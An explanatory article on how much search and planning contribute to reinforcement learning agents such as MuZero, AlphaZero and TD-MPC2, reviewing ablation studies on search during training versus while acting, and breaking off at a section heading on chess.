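# How much planning adds to reinforcement learning agents, and when shallow lookahead is enough

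## What planning is in reinforcement learning, and the three uses an agent makes of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. Some agents learn to react directly to what they observe. Others plan, which *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) defines as using a model of the world, learned or given, to construct imagined futures. Programs that plan have beaten world champions at checkers, chess, Go and poker, and looking further ahead than their opponents is only part of the reason. An agent can also use planning to train itself, and the improvement can last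 after it stops planning.

### The parts of an agent

A delivery robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it delivers a parcel to a nearby desk, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode (one complete run). If it turns right, it enters the near half of an empty corridor. A second step takes it to the far half, and a third takes it to an office, where a delivery earns 5 and ends the episode. The first two steps earn nothing, and the robot can turn back anywhere in the corridor.

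Later rewards usually count for less. The designers choose a discount factor γ (gamma), normally between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the office is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 to a robot at the junction and the desk is worth 2, so the robot should turn right. With γ = 0.5, the office is worth 1.25, less than the desk, so the robot should turn left.

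The robot's policy maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. At the junction, for example, the policy might be 60% left and 40% right. The robot's value function estimates the total discounted reward it can expect from a situation onward. If the robot behaves as well as possible and γ is 0.9, the near half of the corridor is worth 4.5 and the far half 5. In modern agents, a neural network usually produces both the policy and the value estimates, and a half-trained network will get them wrong. Suppose the robot's network estimates 1 for the near half and 4 for the far half.

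The remaining part is the model, which predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning researchers often define it as a learned transition function and a reward predictor, whereas elsewhere in AI "world model" can cover any general-purpose simulator. But a model need not be learned; the rules of chess, for example, are a perfect model of the game.

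### Scoring a sequence of actions

An agent with a model can try out a sequence of h actions without taking any of them. The standard score for the sequence is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₕ)

Here h is the lookahead depth, r₀ to rₕ₋₁ are the rewards the model predicts for the h steps, sₕ is the situation in which the sequence ends, and V(sₕ) is the value function's estimate of the reward that comes afterwards. The agent looks for the sequence with the highest score, takes its first action, and then plans again from the situation it reaches. Where chance plays a part, the score is an average over the possible outcomes. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this rule the h-greedy policy, and with h = 1 it is the ordinary greedy choice.

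At depth 1, the robot scores the left turn at 2 and the right turn at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it mistakenly goes left. At depth 2, turning right and continuing scores 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so it turns right. At depth 3, the sequence reaches the office and the score is exactly 4.05, so the value function no longer affects the score.

A more accurate value function would also have corrected the mistake. If the network had learned that the near half of the corridor is worth 4.5, a search of depth 1 would have arrived at 4.05 too. Much of the disagreement about planning is about how far a good value function can replace a deep search. Searching deeper also has a drawback when the agent has to learn its model, because a deeper search relies less on the value function but more on the model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) expresses this tradeoff as a bound on performance.

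The computation needed for a full tree search also grows, in general, exponentially with the depth h, as *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. Atari video games, a common test for these agents, have up to 18 actions, so there can be 324 sequences of two actions and nearly 1.9 million sequences of five. Practical agents therefore sample some sequences instead of searching all of them.

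### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

The best-known planning agents use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a sampling method that grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, mostly in the directions that look promising. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the version in MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned three board games and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. Each node of the tree is a situation, and each branch is an action. For every branch, the search stores the number of visits N, the average return Q found so far, and the probability P that the policy network gives to that action.

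A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the current situation, the search repeatedly follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) counts the visits to all actions from s. The Q term favours actions that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. MuZero first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, so that the two terms are comparable. The factor c hardly moves: it is about 1.25 for a small search and about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

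When selection reaches an action that the search has never tried, the search expands the tree. The model predicts the reward and the next situation, and the search adds that situation as a new node. The network then evaluates the node by estimating its value and giving probabilities for the actions available there. Older forms of MCTS instead played on to the end of the game with a quick, crude policy, but AlphaZero and MuZero use the network's estimate. Finally, the search backs the result up by adding the discounted rewards to the discounted value of the new node for each branch on the path, as in the h-step score, and updating that branch's average with the result.

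Suppose the robot's search has tried each turn once, so left has an average of 2 and right an average of 0.9. The next several simulations go left and return 2 every time. The bonus for the right turn grows until a simulation takes it. In the near half of the corridor, this simulation goes on for the first time, adds the far half to the tree, and gets an estimate of 4. The return for the right turn is then 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, which raises its average to (0.9 + 3.24) / 2 = 2.07. That is slightly better than left, and most of the remaining simulations will go right.

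After the last simulation, the search turns its visit counts into probabilities. If 30 of 50 simulations went right, the search policy gives going right a probability of 60%, compared with 40% from the network alone. A temperature setting controls how strongly the agent favors the most-visited action. MuZero lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.25 over the course of Atari training. At 0.25, the robot would go right about 84% of the time with the same counts.

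### The loop between search and learning

The search in this example produced a better policy than the one it started from. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used this kind of improvement to train its network, and MuZero uses the same method. AlphaZero had the rules of Go, chess and shogi as its model. The agent plays, searching at every decision, and stores the situations, search policies and outcomes. Training then moves the network's policy toward the stored search policies and its value estimates toward the stored outcomes. The next searches start from the improved network, so they waste fewer simulations and improve on it again. The robot's next search would start with a 60% probability on the right turn and reach the office sooner, and its visit counts would favour the right turn even more heavily.

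MuZero's network learns to predict a policy, a value and a reward. The policy is trained to match the search policy, and the reward to match the observed reward. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards, plus γ¹⁰ times the value that the search assigned to the situation ten steps on. This has the same form as the lookahead score, but uses real rewards instead of predicted ones. The model learns only from these targets, over sequences of five imagined steps. It isn't trained to reconstruct the screen or the board, so MuZero's "imagined future" is a series of internal states from which the network can predict policy, value and reward, and these states need not resemble a picture of the game.

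Theorists regard this as an approximate form of policy iteration, a classical procedure that alternates between estimating a policy's value and using the estimate to improve the policy. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) classes MuZero and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier agent of the same family, as approximate multi-step versions, in which MCTS approximates choosing by the h-step score. In the exact version, according to *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024), a larger h means fewer rounds, but each takes more computation. Setting h = 1 also converges on the best policy. So even in theory, deep lookahead during training is a way to reach that policy faster, and whether it is worth the extra computation depends on the problem.

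### Three uses of the same search

A search during training yields both a set of probabilities and an action, and the agent can use either without the other.

When search supplies training targets, the network learns to predict the search's action probabilities in one pass, without the many simulations the search needed. This is called distillation. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, searches situations stored from earlier play again with the latest network, and uses the new search policy as the target in 80% of its updates. The new searches can't change what the agent did in the stored games, so they show this use of planning by itself.

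When an agent uses search to collect training data, it takes the action the search selects. A robot that follows its policy without search goes left six times in ten and spends most of its training at the desk. If it follows the search instead, it reaches the office more often and has more chances to learn the corridor's value. This would help even if its network were not trained on the search probabilities, because the robot would still learn from different experience.

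Search while acting happens after training. The network no longer changes, so each search improves only the current decision, and the improvement does not carry over to later ones.

Experimenters can remove or weaken each of these uses separately. In Hamrick and colleagues' pseudocode for MuZero, one line draws the agent's action from the search policy, and it can be changed to draw from the network instead. Making that change during training removes search from data collection, and making it after training removes search from acting. To weaken the use of search for computing targets, experimenters limit that search to one step of lookahead. Hamrick and colleagues compared variants of this kind and found that MuZero benefits from search mostly during training.

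### Why the textbook terms do not match

Textbooks divide planning differently, into background planning and decision-time planning. The glossary of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines background planning as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision, and decision-time planning as planning for the decision the agent is about to make. The classic background method is Dyna, in which the model generates simulated experience and the agent learns from it as if it were real. The classic decision-time method is model-predictive control, which optimises a sequence of actions from the current state.

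*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reasonably describes background planning as interaction with a world model "during training" to learn a better policy or value function, but decision-time planning can also happen during training. When MuZero learns Go, it runs 800 simulations before every move of every training game. Each search determines the next move, and its result later becomes a target for the network, so the same search serves as both decision-time and background planning.

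| Use | When | What the result of the search does | Textbook term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for targets | During training | Gives the network a policy to imitate | Background planning |
| Search for data | During training | Picks the action, and so shapes the experience | Decision-time planning |
| Search while acting | After training | Picks the action | Decision-time planning |

The difference matters when reading comparisons of the two styles. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) concluded that decision-time planning does worse than background planning when both are in their classical versions. In their modern versions, decision-time planning can do as well or better when the agent is learning as it plans or transferring to new tasks. This result does not measure how much search adds after training, because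 a decision-time planner may also have searched throughout its training.

### Lookahead depth, reward horizon and episode length

"Long-horizon planning" can refer to any of three lengths. Lookahead depth is the number of actions a search simulates before it relies on the value function. The reward horizon, set by the discount factor, is how far into the future rewards still count in training. Episode length is the length of the runs the agent trains on.

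In MuZero's Atari training, search depth, the discount horizon and episode length differ widely. Each search runs 50 simulations, and each simulation adds at most one node, so the tree could be 50 steps deep only if it never branched. In practice it is shallower, and its branches end at different depths. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward about 230 decisions away still counts for half its value, and one 1,000 decisions away for about 5%. Episodes can run to 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, which is up to 27,000 decisions at one every four frames. In board games the discount factor is 1, so the final result counts in full from the first move, however shallow the search.

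MuZero trains its model over five imagined steps, and its value targets in Atari use ten real steps. Neither number limits how deep the search can go.

Each length can change the robot's behaviour independently of the others. With γ = 0.5, the robot should go left, and a deeper search would not change that. If training ended every episode after two moves, the robot would never reach the office, so its learned value estimates would not include the reward there. With accurate values and γ = 0.9, the robot heads for the office while looking only one step ahead. An observer who saw only this last case, in which the robot passes up a sure reward for a larger, more distant one, could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had made a plan to get there.

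Research on planning agents therefore has to establish how much each use of search contributes to performance, in which domains, and what kind of agent the training produces. The last question bears on some predictions about advanced AI, which hold that trained agents will search precisely over long horizons. If a policy and a value function can learn most of what the search found, an agent's competent pursuit of distant rewards is only weak evidence for those predictions. It is stronger evidence where performance collapses once the search is switched off.

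## The case that planning does most of its work during training

Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind made the fullest attempt to measure the three uses of search separately, and found that search helps MuZero mostly during training. Researchers have since found the same with other agents, but their results also suggest that the benefit of searching after training depends heavily on how the agent learned.

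### Eight tasks and a strong baseline

Three of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies for an agent to control. In Cheetah the agent makes a two-dimensional animal run, in Humanoid it makes a human figure stand up, and in Acrobot it balances a double pendulum upright, where rewards are rare. Two more are Atari games: Ms. Pacman, and Hero, in which the player works through a mine to rescue trapped miners. Minipacman is a toy version of Ms. Pacman that generates a new maze for every game. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and since the player can't pull a box back, one bad push can make it unsolvable. The eighth task is Go on a 9x9 board against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur.

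Before changing anything, Hamrick and colleagues tuned ordinary MuZero for each task. It ran 10 simulations per search in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the rest. The resulting agents solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles and won 72% of their Go games against Pachi, and their Atari and control scores were competitive with the best of the time. The strength of this baseline matters because a cut-down agent could easily have looked nearly as good as a weak one.

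To compare tasks, the team rescaled every score so that a network with random weights gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. In Acrobot, for example, a random network earns about 0.5 and full MuZero about 620, so an agent that earns 203 scores 32.6. Each figure is the median of ten training runs.

### What each use of search added

The simplest variant searches only one step ahead to produce training targets, and the network picks every action without search. This is about as close as MuZero can come to an agent without a model. The other variants add full-depth search for one or more of the three uses.

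| Variant | Search for targets | Search for data | Search while acting | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Targets | Full depth | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Targets and data | Full depth | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full depth | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search during training raised the median score from 46.7 to 90.3, and search while acting after training added the remaining 9.7 points. Using search only to compute training targets or only to generate training data added about 20 points, while using it for both added almost 44. A statistical test detected no interaction between the two uses, so neither seems to be a substitute for the other.

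Results vary much more across tasks than the medians suggest. The table starts with the tasks where the network does best without search while acting.

| Task | Data only | Targets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
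| 9x9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |

Cheetah, Sokoban and Go benefit more from search for targets, while the other five tasks benefit more from search for data. In Sokoban, the agent that used search only to collect data learned nothing. In Acrobot, by contrast, search for targets was useless until the agent also used search to choose its training actions, apparently because the model was poor. When the team also trained the model to reconstruct the agent's observations, the targets-only agent began to earn rewards in Acrobot. The overall pattern held when they retested five of the tasks with this richer model.

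In Hero and Minipacman, the data-only agent beat full MuZero. The Hero result may well be noise, because full MuZero's ten runs ranged from about 16,000 to 37,000 points. In Minipacman the runs varied much less, and the median data-only agent scored higher than the best of the ten full agents. Using full-depth search to compute training targets apparently hurt performance somewhat in that game.

Only Acrobot and Go depend on search while acting. Without it, the Acrobot score falls from 620 to 203, and the share of Go games won against Pachi falls from 72% to 40%. In the other six tasks, the network without search keeps at least 87% of full MuZero's score.

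### How far ahead the training search has to look

Hamrick and colleagues had expected deep search to help learning in Go and Sokoban and to matter less elsewhere. To test this, they varied the search the agent used during training, both for targets and for data, and then scored the network acting without search. They also changed the scale so that 100 stood for the performance of the targets-and-data agent. In Go, a score of 100 in these tests means winning 40% of games against Pachi, not 72% as on the earlier scale.

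They first capped the lookahead depth at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. In most tasks the cap made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, two steps were enough for what the team called "reasonable performance". The rank correlation between depth and score, which would be 1 if a deeper search always gave a better result, was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. It was −0.88 in Minipacman, where deeper searches did worse, and the team detected no effect in Cheetah, Humanoid or Hero. Rank correlation measures how consistently the score rises with depth, not how much it rises, so the figure for Go is compatible with two steps providing most of the benefit.

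In the Go experiment, a network whose training searches stopped after two moves came reasonably close to the playing strength of a network whose training searches had no limit. Neither network searched when it was tested, so the result does not show that a Go program need only look two moves ahead during play. The 32-point difference between 40% and 72% suggests that either network would play much better with search switched on.

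Shallow searches can produce long foresight because each round of training builds on the last. Suppose the value function learns that a certain Go position is lost. A search that starts two moves earlier can now steer away from it, the policy learns to avoid it, and the value estimates for still earlier positions change. After enough rounds, the network's estimates reflect events far beyond the reach of any one search. This is how exact policy iteration can reach the best policy with one step of lookahead.

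The next experiment kept the search depth unlimited but changed how the search explored. MuZero normally applies its selection rule, which includes a bonus for neglected actions, at every level of the tree. The team applied it only at the first 1, 2, 3 or 6 levels, and below that the search sampled actions from the policy network. With one level, the search compares the currently available actions by playing out likely continuations, and needs no tree. Limiting the rule this way made no difference in seven of the eight tasks. Only Go showed signs of benefiting from applying the rule deeper in the tree, and the correlation there, 0.52, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

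The number of simulations mattered much more than either kind of depth. With very few simulations, visit counts make poor targets. After two simulations of the robot's choice at the junction, they could only give going right a probability of 0%, 50% or 100%. For this test, the team instead computed targets by multiplying the network's probability for each action by exp(Q/0.1), where Q is the search's estimate of the return, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. More simulations during training gave better networks in every task, though the evidence was weakest in Go. But in many tasks the largest searches produced worse networks than medium-sized ones. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per decision were sometimes enough to learn well.

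Together, these results suggest that search during training helps mainly by comparing the immediate options often enough to tell which is better. Hamrick and colleagues' summary was that shallow trees with simple rollouts did as well as more complex methods "except in the most difficult reasoning tasks".

### What search adds once training is over

Further tests took agents already trained with full MuZero and varied only how they searched while acting, on seven tasks that excluded Go. Search improved the agents' scores by a median of 7.4 percentage points over acting without it. Adding more search did not generally help. With 625 simulations per decision, agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower than with their usual number. As the number of simulations grew, scores rose in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and showed no clear trend in the other four tasks.

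Other teams have seen the same split between games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improved MuZero's play far more in Go than in Ms. Pacman. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested trained agents in five games and found that their play kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but got worse in Ms. Pacman once searches reached thousands of simulations.

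One obvious possible explanation is the learned model, whose mistakes add up over a long imagined sequence. Hamrick and colleagues therefore had the agents search with the real simulator, which is a perfect model of the game. Performance now rose with the number of simulations in every task except Hero, but searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations beat the usual agent by a median of only about 2 points. The gain was much larger in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator also includes information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so an agent without that information probably couldn't gain as much.

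The most surprising result was that performance collapsed when any amount of breadth-first search replaced MCTS, even with the perfect simulator. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The version tested ignored the policy network, kept the highest value it found along each branch instead of an average, and took the action with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the agent tries each action once and chooses the one that leads to the position with the highest estimated value. An agent that did this played substantially worse than one that followed its policy network without searching.

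Since the model was perfect, the problem must have been the value function. It was trained mostly on states the policy visits, so its estimates for states the policy avoids were unreliable. MCTS rarely reaches those states because the policy network guides its search, while breadth-first search explores them too and picks the highest estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

Learned models have a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) replaced the value function in the search with random playouts and found that the model was less accurate for policies unlike the one that collected the training data. When the policy no longer guided the search, the learned model fell further behind a perfect one in every task except the Atari game Breakout.

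Experiments in robot control show even more clearly how much a planner can depend on a learned policy. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021), Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues used a planner to control a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The planner had a perfect simulator and the exact reward function, and it considered 2,000 action sequences of 30 steps each. Without a learned policy to suggest actions, its best score for walking forward was 13, while a good agent gets about 480. In a test in *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a more recent planning agent, the learned policy alone scored 458 and the planner without the policy scored 7.

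Even the small gain from search while acting comes partly from training. Search works when a trained policy and value function guide it, and by then the policy can usually find a good action without searching.

### Unfamiliar mazes

People often argue that planning should help in new situations, where habits fail. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman by training agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then trying them on new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same generator, and others used a hand-made layout resembling the original arcade game.

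With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. With the perfect simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on the fewest mazes, though performance began to fall at 3,125 simulations. These gains levelled off far below the score of an agent trained directly on the kind of maze in the test, so search made up for a little unfamiliarity but could not replace the missing training.

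This raises doubts about whether planning will make agents flexible. Even with a perfect model, search can't do much to make up for a policy and value function that don't work in a new situation, and it isn't clear why the agent needs a model if they do.

### What Hamrick and colleagues concluded

The team's main conclusion was that search is useful for learning but that "simple and shallow forms of planning may be sufficient". They drew practical lessons from this. A search that explores carefully only at the first step doesn't need a tree and is much easier to run in parallel. Ordinary model-free methods can replace a search that looks only one step ahead, without any planning software, so some domains may not need model-based methods for a strong final result. In many standard tasks, it may be sensible to skip search after training and spend the computation on learning more from stored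 experience. Two years later, in the talk *Understanding and Improving Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick (2023) again described planning as "incredibly useful during an agent's training".

They limited their claims more carefully than some summaries of their work do. They made claims about "most environments", named Acrobot and Go as exceptions, and noted that they had studied single tasks that were mostly deterministic and fully visible to the agent.

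### The hard tasks behind the median

The median score across eight tasks does not reflect how low the worst scores are. With the mean instead, the agent that searches only in training gets 81, not 90.3, and search while acting adds 19 points, about twice as much. The published figures are correct, and the full table is in the appendix. But the finding that search after training adds about 10 points holds for a typical task in this collection, and is a poor forecast for a new task unless one already knows whether it resembles Cheetah or Go.

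Shallow planning may suffice because the chosen tasks don't require much reasoning. Hamrick and colleagues wrote that many popular environments may not fully test an agent's ability to reason, possibly including ones that seem to need it, such as Sokoban. Their trained network solves 85% of its Sokoban puzzles without search. This could be because Sokoban at this difficulty is largely a matter of recognising patterns, or because the network has learned to do some planning of its own, but we can't tell which from the scores.

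Researchers in neighbouring fields have had a more general version of this argument. In a debate at CCN (2022), a conference on cognitive science, neuroscience and AI, they asked whether any problems really need planning and what would define them, given how much agents had achieved without it. The objection seems right, and it limits what the experiment shows about planning in general, but the result still holds for the benchmarks researchers had been using to argue for planning.

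### The combinations nobody ran

Turning each of three uses of search on or off gives eight possible agents, and Hamrick and colleagues trained five. These include all four that don't search after training but only one that does, and that one also used search during training for both targets and data. The experiment therefore measures how much search after training adds to a network that has spent its whole training learning to imitate that search, but not how much it would add to a network that hadn't been trained this way.

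TD-MPC2 is a control agent that uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead, both when it collects data and when it acts after training. Its network learns from the planner's data by an ordinary model-free method, rather than by imitating the planner. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the network with the planner. The two were about equal on an easy walking task. On the hardest tasks, making a humanoid or a dog run, the network struggled to improve while the planner did well, so planning while acting helped this agent a great deal there.

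Wang and colleagues then trained the network to imitate the planner, so that search also supplied training targets, in addition to its other two uses. Across 28 Control Suite tasks, the network performed nearly as well as the planner and could replace it where a robot has to react fast. The whole agent also learned faster than TD-MPC2, reaching a good standard on the seven hardest tasks in about 90,000 steps, compared with 360,000.

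The gain came from training the value function to evaluate the better policy network. Using that network only to suggest actions to the planner brought no improvement. TD-MPC2's value function estimates what its weak policy network would achieve. The planner relies on those estimates at the end of each short imagined sequence, so a weak policy network makes the planner worse.

This supports the view that search is most valuable during training. It also changes how to interpret the 9.7 points in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, because the benefit of search after training depends on how much the network has already learned from search. Even in the same running tasks, that benefit can be large or barely noticeable.

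Byravan and colleagues had found something similar with a different planner and learning method. In their hardest task, a simulated robot had to move from one pose to another, with thousands of possible targets. When the planner chose half of the training actions, the agent did clearly better than a model-free agent as long as it kept planning. Without the planner, its network did no better than the model-free one. Using planning only to collect training data therefore didn't improve the network, whereas in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment it had raised the median by 20 points. When Byravan and colleagues also trained the network to imitate the actions taken in training, it matched the planner. Some of that improvement didn't come from planning, because imitation also helped the agent that never planned. The team concluded that planning with learned models is no "silver bullet", and on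 simple walking tasks the planner made little difference to the final result.

The only direct comparison on a physical task comes from a small experiment in *Motus2* (2026), which presents a system for robot hands. The experiment tests further training with a world model and planning at the moment of action, separately and together. When planning, the system generates several candidate actions and picks the best. Training alone raised the success rate from 65% to 72.5%, planning alone raised it to 67.5%, and the two together raised it to 75%. The proportions resemble those in the MuZero experiment, but each figure is based on 40 attempts, so the 2.5 points from planning represent one extra success.

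### How much a network really absorbs

If search helps mainly during training, the network must be learning what the search finds. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, measured this directly for one narrow skill. They added a hand-written rule that directed an AlphaZero-style agent's search towards forced moves, such as blocking an opponent who is about to win. They could switch the rule on or off independently in training and testing. All the agents searched with 32 simulations when tested, so the experiment tests the effect of the rule and not of search as a whole.

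In Gomoku, an agent that had never had the rule found the necessary defence in 13.8% of positions, compared with 26.3% for an agent that had trained with the rule and then lost it. In full-sized Go, the figures were 0.6% and 33.8%. The network had therefore learned some of the defence by training with the rule. However, both agents scored almost 100% when the rule was turned on, so most of the behaviour still depended on having it active.

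That comparison is harsher than it looks, because the rule gives the search the right answer, which guarantees a near-perfect score, and the agents had trained from scratch for only 40 rounds. The results on unfamiliar patterns are more worrying for the idea that networks absorb their searches. In Gomoku, training with the rule gave an advantage of 17.3 points on defensive patterns of a familiar kind but only 1.3 on patterns with a different structure. Minipacman agents also struggled in unfamiliar mazes. What a network learns from search seems to help in situations like those it trained on, but may not help much in others.

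### Learning a model without planning on it

In the MuZero experiment, the one-step agent's model learned to predict one step ahead, while every other variant's model learned to predict five. Predicting further ahead is harder, and it can teach a network to detect useful features of its situation even if the agent never plans. Some of the 20-point gains may therefore come from better model training rather than search. Hamrick and colleagues acknowledged that their results reflect both.

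Muesli, an agent developed by Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), shows how large this effect could be. They trained it to predict five steps ahead, but its learning updates look only one step ahead and it never searches to choose an action. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 1,041% of a human player's, and MuZero's was 1,047%, a difference well within the margin of error. When Hessel and colleagues cut the model's training to one step, performance dropped, although the agent's lookahead stayed the same. Muesli also has a better rule for updating its policy than the one-step MuZero, so we can't attribute the whole difference between those two agents to the model. But Muesli's results do establish that an agent can match MuZero on Atari without deep search, in training or afterwards.

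Muesli also won about 75% of its games against Pachi in 9x9 Go. It was still weaker than a comparable agent that searched throughout, and adding search after training made up only part of the difference.

A second experiment separates the two effects more cleanly and also addresses the complaint about single tasks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021, a team that included Hamrick) used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels endlessly. The team trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on levels they had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model-free agent built to be as similar to MuZero as possible scored 0.36. The same agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a five-step model but never planned with it, and MuZero itself scored 0.50. Learning a model therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds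 of MuZero's advantage over the model-free agent, and planning with it accounted for the rest. Extra training objectives that made the model more informative raised MuZero's score to 0.64, a larger gain than planning had provided.

"Planning" here covers everything MuZero does with its model, including producing training targets, generating data and choosing actions at test time. Anand and colleagues did not separate these uses, and they noted that very shallow planning might be enough in the games they studied.

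### New tasks

Anand and colleagues tested agents on new goals as well as new game layouts. For the new goals they used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unfamiliar ones, and the model-free agent in 6.8%. After training on 45, the gap narrowed to 17.7% against 10.8%. When the agents could practise the new tasks, MuZero did better in the ten-task version (94.1% against 80.1%) and slightly worse in the larger one. Planning helped with new tasks, but without practice both agents failed most attempts.

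The team's explanations mostly concern training. The model had learned from data about the old tasks, and the agent still had to discover what the new task rewarded before it could plan. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) addressed the data problem with another agent derived from MuZero, which first explored without any rewards and then learned specific tasks. The agent did better than a model-free counterpart at both stages. Transferring the model and the policy from the exploration stage contributed most to its success, and changes in the environment between the stages reduced the benefit. Byravan and colleagues found less benefit from transferring models between locomotion tasks. Even a model from the same task hardly sped up learning, because the agent still lacked a policy that could suggest sensible actions to the planner.

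These studies partly answer the objection about single tasks. They extend the case for learning with a model to new levels and new goals, where much also depends on what the agent learned beforehand. None of them repeats, across many tasks, the full separation of planning's roles in computing targets, gathering data and acting. Hamrick and colleagues also called for similar studies in settings with more randomness and more hidden information, but no comparably thorough study has yet been done there.

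## The case that search while acting still matters

Go and chess provide the strongest evidence that a trained network plays well below its potential when it acts without search. Hamrick and colleagues found that search while acting helped in 9x9 Go, and the benefit is far larger on the full 19x19 board with a stronger network and longer searches.

### What search adds in Go

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, in the same loop of search and learning that AlphaZero later used. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained the final version for about 40 days on 29 million games, then entered it in a tournament both with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played the move it assigned the highest probability, reached 3,055.

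Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is d points higher, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. With a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network should win about one game in 211,000. That figure is an extrapolation, because the ratings depend on results against programs of intermediate strength, but even a large error would leave the raw network with almost no chance. In 9x9 Go, search raised the win rate against Pachi from 40% to 72%, which by the same formula is a gain of only about 230 points.

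The raw network was still a good player. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament, using search and 176 graphics processors. By the formula, the raw network should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan and about 2% against AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016. After training, a single pass of the network was therefore nearly as strong as an earlier program that used search, and adding search still raised its rating by over 2,000 points.

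Some of the gap may arise because the tournament searches were longer than those used in training. In an earlier run with a smaller network, a training search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, less than a tenth of the time allowed in the tournament. The network had probably never been trained to imitate searches as long as the tournament's. The 2,130-point gap measures what a user loses by switching search off, but it overstates how much the network failed to learn from its training.

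### Longer searches in Go and Atari

MuZero uses the same algorithm for Go and Atari, so its results in the two can be compared. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it in Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. It kept getting stronger as the searches got longer, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model of the game. The learned model therefore still worked in searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

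MuZero trained on Atari with 50 simulations. Its average score over 57 games rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

The team also tested the Go and Ms. Pacman networks at successive stages of training, with different amounts of search. Search helped throughout training in both games, and it helped much more in Go. The network keeps learning from search without matching its performance, as one would expect if improving the network also improves the searches it guides.

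Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. That can be only part of the explanation, since Hamrick and colleagues found that even a perfect simulator added little in most of their tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggested that models help most in "precision planning domains", which seems more convincing. In Go, one careless move can lose a large group of stones, and the opponent is looking for such mistakes. Over a hundred moves or more, playing modestly better moves can produce a very one-sided result. Mistakes matter less in Atari, because many actions in a game like Ms. Pacman are about equally good.

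### One move of lookahead in chess

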